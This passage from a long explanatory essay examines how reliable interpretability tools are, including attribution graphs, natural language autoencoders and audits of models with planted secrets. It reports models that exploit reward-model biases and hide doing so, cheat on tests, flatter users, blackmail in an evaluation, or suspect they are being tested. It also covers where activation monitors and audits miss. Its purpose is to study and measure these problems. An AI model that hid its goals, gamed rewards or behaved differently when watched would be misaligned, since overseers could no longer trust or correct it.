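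In a joint report from 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe a graph of the Dallas example for Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model. Gemma also activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, with shortcuts alongside. The finding therefore isn't peculiar to Haiku, but replicating a chosen success is little evidence of how the method performs on other prompts.

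Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to how GPT-2 small completes a range of years, which researchers already partly understood. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years later than the starting year. Goodfire's graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" contained features that promote large numbers, as expected. But some did so whatever the starting year, so they could promote 62 even when that year ended in 90. The researchers selected by hand which features to present, so this comparison has no success rate either.

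Tests of the rhyming result in other models have had the most varied outcomes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models using 985 opening lines. They distinguish forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to produce a later word, from backward planning, in which it also shapes the words leading up to that word. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, compared with normal rhyming accuracy of about 60 per cent. The words before the rhyme also changed, but not in ways that made the new rhyme easier to reach. These models therefore seemed to plan forward but showed little sign of the backward planning seen in Haiku. On a simpler task, the largest model did both, choosing "an" over "a" because it was about to write "accountant".

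Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models by replacing the activations at the newline with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in 63 per cent of completions at the best layer, with a 95 per cent interval from 48 to 78 per cent. The interval is wide because they had only five pairs of prompts and correctly treated the 20 completions from each pair as related. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including the largest, which has 70 billion weights. Probes could still predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family, so the information was there, but the other models apparently didn't use it.

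Jacopin tested four models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Injecting a word's features at the newline had a strong but brief effect. In one set of tests, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but there was no good evidence that the injection redirected the rhyme. The result also depended on small choices. In one model, injecting a different feature raised the effect on the target word's probability from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline. Jacopin notes that studies that rely on one hand-picked feature, including the original, don't report the resulting variance.

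These results support the claim that some language models plan rhymes at the newline, but contradict the claim that capable models generally do. They can't be used to estimate the share of models that plan this way, because the researchers chose models that were open and affordable. Jacopin thinks the negative result limits where the original finding applies rather than refuting it, because Haiku is far larger than the models tested and the original study used a different method to find features.

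Researchers have extended the method to other kinds of network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that also takes images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which covers image generators, each graph explains one feature at one position and one step of the generation process, so it is even less clear how many graphs would explain an image. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping of features. If this works reliably, a team could process a large random sample of prompts without judging each graph individually.

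### What an existence proof can support

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context. Such a claim doesn't require a success rate. For example, one well-tested couplet is enough to show that a language model can prepare for a word before reaching it, however many other couplets the researchers tried.

When tests are weak, some false hypotheses pass by chance, and selecting those cases can make a mechanism appear to exist when it doesn't. But chance is a poor explanation for the poetry results, because few lines would end in "green" without the injection. Lindsey and colleagues also tried to choose their cases before running the follow-up experiments, so that good results would not influence the choice. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether "planning" accurately describes what they found.

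Exploration also has to come before some measurements. Ma and Rui could estimate how often the newline controls the rhyme because someone had already suggested looking there. *What's the plan?* (2026) measures backward planning by removing the first line of a couplet, having the model regenerate the last word of the second, and recording how often that word still belongs to the expected rhyme family. Within 18 months of the original study, a surprising observation had led to several experiments that measured defined quantities, some with intervals. If Anthropic's researchers had been required to supply an error rate first, they might never have published the observation.

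Lindsey and colleagues also argue that qualitative investigations are ultimately the best judge of a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They are right that a good average score doesn't guarantee that anyone learns something from the graphs. But people trust microscopes partly because they can check what they see in other ways and have learned to recognise artefacts. Attribution graphs may have artefacts too. In the graph for 36 + 59, Haiku appears to use "lookup table" features, including one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometric structure, so the lookup tables may partly be an artefact of the transcoders, and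 more case studies using the same method would not settle whether they are.

An existence proof also can't show how often a mechanism occurs. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku "routinely" reasons through intermediate steps and that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception". Both claims may well be true of the prompts they investigated, but applying them to Haiku's behaviour in general requires a defined population of prompts, which is missing.

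The defence is weakest for claims of absence, which are what a safety auditor often needs. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. The method would reveal such a goal with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the goal exists falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method would detect such a goal 25 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7.7 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require a detection rate of about 91 per cent. The 25 per cent figure comes from the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight, and the true rate for hidden goals could be much lower. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that a failure to find problems would probably justify only "a very modest update" towards believing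 that a model is safe.

Examining more prompts helps less when the graphs share a cause of failure. If each graph had an independent 25 per cent chance of revealing the goal, ten graphs would all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. But if the transcoder has no feature for the goal, all ten will miss it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) similarly found no suitable planning features for code or cooking, but allows that the models may still plan in those areas using mechanisms that the features don't capture.

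A claim that something is absent can have a bound if the claim is narrow enough. To avoid relying on a transcoder, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the newline in one small Gemma model with those from a poem that differed only in the rhyme it set up. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 of 1,260 without it, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 per cent. The result applies to seven prompt pairs and one position in the text. An auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't know which position to test or what change in behaviour to expect.

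## Text explanations of activations, where the truth cannot be observed

The attribution graphs of Haiku could show only concepts for which the transcoder had learned a feature. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method with no fixed list of features, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes the activations at a single token and produces a few short paragraphs of English about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method and its use in examining Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anyone with the text that the model was reading can check the sentences in an NLA's explanation that concern that text, but nobody has known correct answers for checking the sentences about what the model believes or intends.

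### From activations to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives the activations h from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, in a slot that normally holds a word. It also receives a fixed prompt to describe h in four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor reads only that text and computes an estimate ĥ of h.

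An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word, so training begins with imitation. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 many passages and asked it to list what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one breaks off. They trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Then they switched to reinforcement learning, which makes the verbaliser more likely to write texts from which the reconstructor can closely approximate h. A penalty keeps the writing close to its earlier style.

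The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average of all the activations, ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and E averages over activations from a large collection of text. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average leaves a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA leaves 0.15, for example, the FVE is 0.7. The imitation stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

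The FVE compares lists of numbers, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the sentences in between are true.

### Why a good reconstruction can rest on false sentences

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify activations, which is all the reconstructor needs, without describing them correctly. Two people who both mistake the post office for a bank can still give each other good directions. The verbaliser and reconstructor can share mistakes in the same way because they train together.

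For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, the NLA's text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the passage didn't name. This false claim still points towards Korean history, so it could help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this effect by deleting single claims and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened. It worsened more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when the false claims were related to the passage than when they were unrelated. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any individual claim. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users of these NLAs still use the reconstruction score as their main criterion.

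Squared error also cannot distinguish some explanations with different meanings. Suppose one text implies that an activation is either 4 or 6, with equal probability, and another implies a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. In both cases, the best single guess is 5 and the expected squared error is 1. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the verbaliser on the whole distribution of activations compatible with a text. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims.

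A higher FVE doesn't always make the text more useful, either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the texts became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model might have solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

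Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence against a worse failure, in which the two copies develop a private code. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled the snippets and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

### Claims about the input

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied false claims, or confabulations, by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on text of the kind used to train language models. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted every checkable claim from each explanation and judged whether the text supported it. It also sorted the claims by how specific they were, into themes (the text concerns the records of a Korean dynasty), entities (it mentions a particular king) and details such as quotations.

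Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most of the false claims had some connection to the text. The researchers describe the overall rate of false claims as substantial and roughly constant through training. Lek and colleagues' result implies that the rate grew in the open models they trained, so the trend may depend on the model or the training recipe.

This rate qualifies as an error rate because the text supplies the ground truth and researchers can draw passages at random from a stated collection. The main complication is that the judge also makes mistakes. Suppose it marks 30 per cent of claims as false, but misjudges one true claim in ten and one false claim in ten. If f is the real share of false claims, then 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.3, so f is 25 per cent. A team can estimate the judge's error rates for this correction by checking a sample of its verdicts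 by hand.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim made at the final token. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so users of an NLA can put more trust in them, and a report could give separate error rates for repeated and isolated claims. But ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context and the same verbaliser describes them, so a habitual mistake would recur too.

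Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit the confabulation rate to claims about the input. An auditor can't assume that it also applies to claims about the model's beliefs, and there is good reason to think the two rates could differ. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made those claims substantially more accurate. Because the judge could not grade claims about beliefs, this kind of training could make an NLA look more reliable without improving its claims about beliefs.

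### Claims about what the model would do

Researchers can check some claims that go beyond the input by running the model again and seeing what it does. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced it. A language model then judged from the NLA's text for the final square whether Qwen had been misled.

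Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 steps of training, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method helped much. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt. They also cite earlier work in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. So an NLA's explanation of why a model gave an answer deserves considerable caution, even when the NLA describes the subject matter well.

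NLAs did better at revealing facts that Qwen couldn't report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen for a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA texts for four to eight tokens than from the document itself. The researchers checked its answers against records about the writers.

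These tests can't always establish where the information came from. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods for describing activations in words and found that the descriptions often reflected the knowledge of the model writing them more than that of the model under study. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two should differ less in what they know. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could still infer something from the activations that the original model never inferred, and the resulting sentence would look the same as a correct report.

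### Does the model suspect a test?

The most important use of NLAs so far is studying evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Claude behaved well because it suspected a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real engineer.

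Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check such a sentence because they can't observe the model's true belief. They could ask the model afterwards, but it might work out the answer only when asked, and it might not answer honestly. Instead, they looked for changes in the NLA's output under conditions that should strengthen or weaken the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

The researchers drew 50 random tokens from each reply and had a language model read the NLA's text for each. If at least one text indicated awareness of a test, they counted the whole transcript as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97 per cent of the time, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 93 to 99 per cent if the texts were a random sample. This provides an error rate for the grader's reading of the NLA's text, but not for what the text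 said about Claude.

The comparison with real use covered 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the NLA indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 per cent on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1 per cent in conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

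These differences are strong evidence that the NLA's output depends on something that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be the artificiality of the prompt or a benchmark format, rather than a belief about being tested. A similar confusion may have affected the comparison data, where the NLA flagged two of 50 coding conversations from inside Anthropic. Both were about designing evaluations, so Claude could have represented the idea of an evaluation because it was the topic of the conversation.

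For eleven evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the prompts to look more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory and wanted help identifying it. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven. Some of the differences could be due to chance, and awareness could not fall much on evaluations where it was already near zero. The subject matter alone can't explain the decreases, because the rewrites kept the task the same. But the rewrites also changed the format and tone, so Šekrst and Geld's alternatives remain possible.

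In a third test, the researchers changed Claude's activations directly. They computed a direction by contrasting a prompt that said the model was being tested with a similar control prompt. Adding this direction raised the NLA's measure of awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. This shows that the verbaliser responds to the change in the activations. It is weaker evidence about what Claude believes, because the direction came from a prompt that mentions testing and may represent only that topic.

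These comparisons don't turn the percentages into probabilities, because the percentages depend on how many texts each transcript has. If each text had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of indicating awareness, about 22 per cent of transcripts would count as aware with 50 texts each, and about 63 per cent with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which Claude openly mentioned a test, partly because the remark was a small part of a long reply. If signs of a suspicion appear at only 10 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 10 per cent of the time. But even the tokens next to Claude's open remarks produced NLA texts with no sign of awareness, so sampling doesn't explain all the misses.

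### Steering with an edited explanation

Researchers can also edit an NLA's text and test whether the edit changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's text referred repeatedly to a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then passed both versions of the text through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction to add to the model's activations:

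h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, Opus stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This success rate is only indirect evidence for the original explanation. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn text about a mouse into a change that produces a mouse, but that change might have worked even if the verbaliser had been wrong about the rabbit. The failures are also hard to interpret, because Opus might store its plan in a different layer or spread it across several tokens. Replacing the activations outright with the reconstructed "mouse" version had no effect on Opus, but it consistently worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research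 had found the plan.

In another experiment, a user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the NLA's text to describe even numbers as penalised, without putting the desired answer into it. Adding the resulting direction at a single token produced more odd answers than adding a random direction. They take this as evidence that the NLA had captured a belief about the reward that influenced Opus's choice.

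Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but they note that the added direction may act like a new instruction in the prompt. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and the edit could have the same effect in all three cases.

Some NLA claims led to predictions that researchers could check without knowing what the model believed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's texts indicated that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found prompts that had been translated into English with answers still in the original language. This is good evidence for that explanation, but as with the Haiku case studies, selected successes don't provide a success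 rate. The researchers also tested NLAs on a model with a planted secret, where they knew the right answer.

### Known effects and unknown interpretations

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain and can't return it to exactly the same state for a second experiment. Researchers with access to a neural network can read every weight and activation and repeat an intervention as often as they like. They can even control small numerical differences between computers. The behaviour with odd and even numbers was sensitive to these differences, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service, but they could repeat it under the original settings. Few sciences therefore have ground truth as good as that for effects inside a network.

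The step from those effects to a sentence in human terms has no ground truth. A team could know every number in Opus's activations during the blackmail test, and the result of every possible change to them, and still disagree about whether "Opus believes this is a test" was true. More experiments would resolve some of the disagreement. For example, the team could separate a prompt's format from its purpose by comparing a benchmark question pasted in by a real user with a test that looks exactly like ordinary use. But after ruling out format, tone and topic as explanations, they would still have to decide what makes a state a belief.

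Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard belief as a hidden quantity that the model has to some degree, much as a doctor regards a patient's pain. On this view, there is a fact about whether the sentence about Opus is correct, but nobody can observe it. Many philosophers would agree that beliefs are real internal states, distinguished by what they do, such as combining with goals to produce action. Researchers could then, in principle, measure an error rate for claims about belief, but they would first have to agree on a test for that role.

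The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a different view, on which a system believes something if attributing the belief to it is the best way to predict its behaviour. Belief claims would then be testable through behaviour, at least where their predictions differ. If "Opus believes this is a test" and "Opus recognises a benchmark" led to the same predictions in every situation, there might be no further fact about which was right. Eliminativist philosophers regard belief as part of a mistaken everyday theory of the mind. On their view, there would be no correct answer to whether a language model believes something, and only claims about effects could have error rates.

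Šekrst and Geld don't choose between these views. They claim that the existing experiments fit several descriptions, and this holds whichever view is right. One practical response is to replace the claim about belief with one about behaviour, such as "Opus would have acted differently if the prompt had contained no signs of a test". Researchers can check whether this is true by removing the signs and running the model again, as Bazzani and Mossing did with the misleading marks. The new claim is narrower, though. A model might suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and an auditor might still want to know that.

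### Using the tools anyway

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities without waiting for these questions to be settled. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. As of December 2026, it gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Another is that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

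Lindsey writes that as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. NLAs are of limited use for this because the original version generates about 500 tokens per activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of explanations needed by averaging activations over a stretch of tokens. This helped reveal invented facts that persisted throughout a passage, but it hid a secret word that was detectable mainly at the start of a reply.

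An operator can measure some of a monitor's errors by having people investigate its alerts and count how many point to misconduct that the record confirms. To measure its misses, the operator would also need cases where the model had a bad intention but left no visible sign of it. Nobody can identify those cases from ordinary transcripts.

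## Models with planted secrets, where the right answer is known

Researchers can plant a secret in a model and see whether a method finds it, whereas they have no known answer to check against when they study what Claude believes during a safety test. They call models with planted secrets "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. With enough of them, researchers can count how often a method misses a secret, reports one that isn't there, or points to the wrong part of a network. It is less clear whether those rates apply to models without planted secrets.

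### Writing the answer into a network

The most complete ground truth comes from Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, without any training. One program computes the share of letters so far that are "x". An early step marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks.

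Because the compiler assigns each step to a component, researchers can score a proposed circuit against the true one. Suppose the true circuit has 20 edges and a search returns 25, of which 18 are right. Then 28 per cent of the reported edges are wrong, and the search missed 10 per cent of the true ones. Miller and colleagues found that even the true circuit depends on how researchers replace activations.

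Compiled networks look little like trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and each quantity has its own place in the activations. InterpBench, a collection that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, contains trained networks that still follow a known circuit. The researchers pair each step of a program with a component of the network. They run the program on one input, but give one step the value it would have had on another input. They then train the network to produce the same output as the program when they swap the paired component's activations in the same way. They also train it to keep its output unchanged when they swap the activations of a component that has no paired step.

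Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a large language model, not a mechanism. They train a finished model further on examples or descriptions of the behaviour, so they know what they taught it but not how the model produces it. They can check the claim "this model secretly favours one country" against what they planted, but they have no known answer to compare with a circuit that is supposed to produce the favouritism.

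### An audit of one hidden objective

Companies often train chatbots to write replies that score well with a second network, called a reward model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to secretly exploit flaws in reward models. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, it was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues found that it also acted on biases left out of this further training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim in addition to the specific behaviors it was trained on.

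Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its secret. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it messages, and failed. Three successes out of three give 95 per cent confidence that similar teams would succeed more than 37 per cent of the time, but only on this model. Because only one team failed, it is also impossible to tell whether it lacked access or skill.

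Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have since used AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent won this auditing game 42 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model with the planted secret, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search those documents.

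In a real audit, such data might be very rare or not exist, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a new SAE on generic text only. An agent won if its report established that the model knew its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These agents used a different language model and different software from the one that won 42 per cent of the time, so the two rates aren't comparable.

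The NLA's success also depended on inside knowledge. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have had no such guide to the right layer, and might have done worse.

Another language model assigned the score. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted that model's instructions until its grades matched theirs. Because they used those reports to tune the grader, the match isn't an independent estimate of its error rate.

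### Fifty-six models, fourteen secrets

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests and cheating on impossible programming tests. The researchers planted each one in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models to keep the behaviour secret. Some models only imitated replies that gave nothing away, while others also learned from examples of confessions to avoid. Each combination is a separate model, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

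An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the most successful tool, which required no access to activations. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the model being tested continued them as plain text outside any conversation.

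Tools that read or changed activations had mixed effects. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and only imitated discreet replies, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained against examples of confessions, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. For the model that cheated on programming tests, an SAE revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A miss rate from this kind of experiment therefore applies to the tool and the agent together.

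### Many runs on one model are not many models

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with every tool, which gives 896 runs per tool. Runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than 896 runs on different models would. If there are k models with m runs each, and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same model, the runs are worth about

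km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 896 runs would be worth about 105. A single model with the same correlation could never be worth more than two independent runs, even if the agent audited it a million times. The published success rates for the NLA are in this position. More runs would show more precisely how often an agent finds that one secret, but not how often it would find another.

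Some models in *AuditBench* also have the same planted secret. The default agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs across four models, but identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If all 896 runs were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error around the default success rate would be about 3 percentage points. If runs on the same model always agreed, it would be about 13 points, and if all runs on the same behaviour agreed, about 25. The true margin is somewhere between 3 and 25 points. Comparisons between tools are more reliable than any single success rate, because every tool was tested on the same models.

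Even the widest of these margins assumes that the 14 behaviours are a random sample of some larger set, but the researchers chose them, and there is no list of the secrets a model could have to sample from. They also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which could make the tools look slightly better than they would on new models.

### Innocent models and false accusations

A miss rate should be reported with a false-accusation rate, because an auditor who accused every model of everything would never miss a secret. *AuditBench* doesn't provide a false-accusation rate. It gives an agent with one correct guess and nine wrong ones the same score as an agent whose ten guesses are all versions of the correct answer.

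Wrong guesses are also hard to score, because knowing that the planted answer is right doesn't establish that every other answer is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing faults, so an agent that reports an unplanted behaviour may have made something up or may have found a real problem.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models when they tested Anthropic's pre-release audits. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. With only two benign models, the true false-accusation rate could be as high as 78 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Bounding it below 5 per cent would take 59 benign models with no false accusations. The sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the test is also weak evidence about models that have.

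### Does looking inside beat asking?

An auditor may use an interpretability tool to find a secret that they could have found with less effort by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the 720 planted models in *Pando* to measure what a tool adds. Each model is given ten facts, such as a car's price, colour and condition, and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy the car. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. A rule that uses two facts could be "buy if the car is used and costs less than $30,000".

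A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason based on facts that the rule doesn't use, so the car model's reason might be about colour and brand. The remaining third learned to give only the answer. There are 20 models for every combination of explanation, tree depth and type of decision.

To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues gave a language model ten random inputs, the planted model's answers, and the tool's output for the same inputs. The language model guessed the rule, and another applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the planted model's answers to those new inputs that it predicted correctly. For comparison, they repeated the procedure without the tool's output, and again with that output replaced by the text the planted model produced when made to continue "yes, because" or "no, because".

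Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can help. Let D be the examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Then the best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

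The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Each figure covers about 240 models and has a 90 per cent interval of roughly 2 points either way.

| Information used | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
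| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Examples and a search over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. When it gave no explanation or a false one, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. This method uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affects the answer. SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

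The last row of the table comes from a program that uses no information from inside the model. It generates 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a vote among them. With false explanations, it did about as well as relevance patching. The program had an unfair advantage, because it was built on the assumption that the rule was a decision tree. But the comparison suggests that knowing the form of the answer can help almost as much as access to the network.

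*Pando* also gives error rates for the individual facts in an explanation. Zhong and colleagues found which facts each model uses by changing one at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For models without explanations, on average 10 per cent of the facts named with the help of relevance patching were wrong, compared with 31 per cent of those named from the examples alone. The guessed rules left out 26 per cent of the true facts with relevance patching and 41 per cent without it. These rates are for inputs, not for components inside the network. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as decision trees.

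Scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether the rule used a fact, while scores from most other tools depended mainly on which fact it was. This probably explains the SAE results, since a feature for a car's condition fires when the text says the car is used, whether or not this affects the decision.

*Pando*'s intervals are unusually informative because Zhong and colleagues calculated them across separately trained models. But all 720 models started from Gemma-2-2B, and the researchers discarded any that scored below 95 per cent accuracy on their rule. A smaller test would have been much less reliable. When an AI agent tried to improve on the interpretability tools, a quick check with only four models gave the same code 83.5 per cent in one run and 77.3 per cent in another.

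### When an error rate carries over to ordinary models

Suppose a method misses 5 per cent of the secrets in 1,000 planted models. Applying that figure to an ordinary model requires the two to be alike in whatever makes a secret easy or hard to find. If models come in several kinds, and the method misses a share eₖ of the secrets in kind k, its overall miss rate is

Σ πₖeₖ,

where πₖ is the share of models of kind k. Researchers could measure each eₖ on planted models and then use the values of πₖ for ordinary ones. This works only if they know those values, if every kind of ordinary model has a planted counterpart, and if secrets of the same kind are equally hard to find in both.

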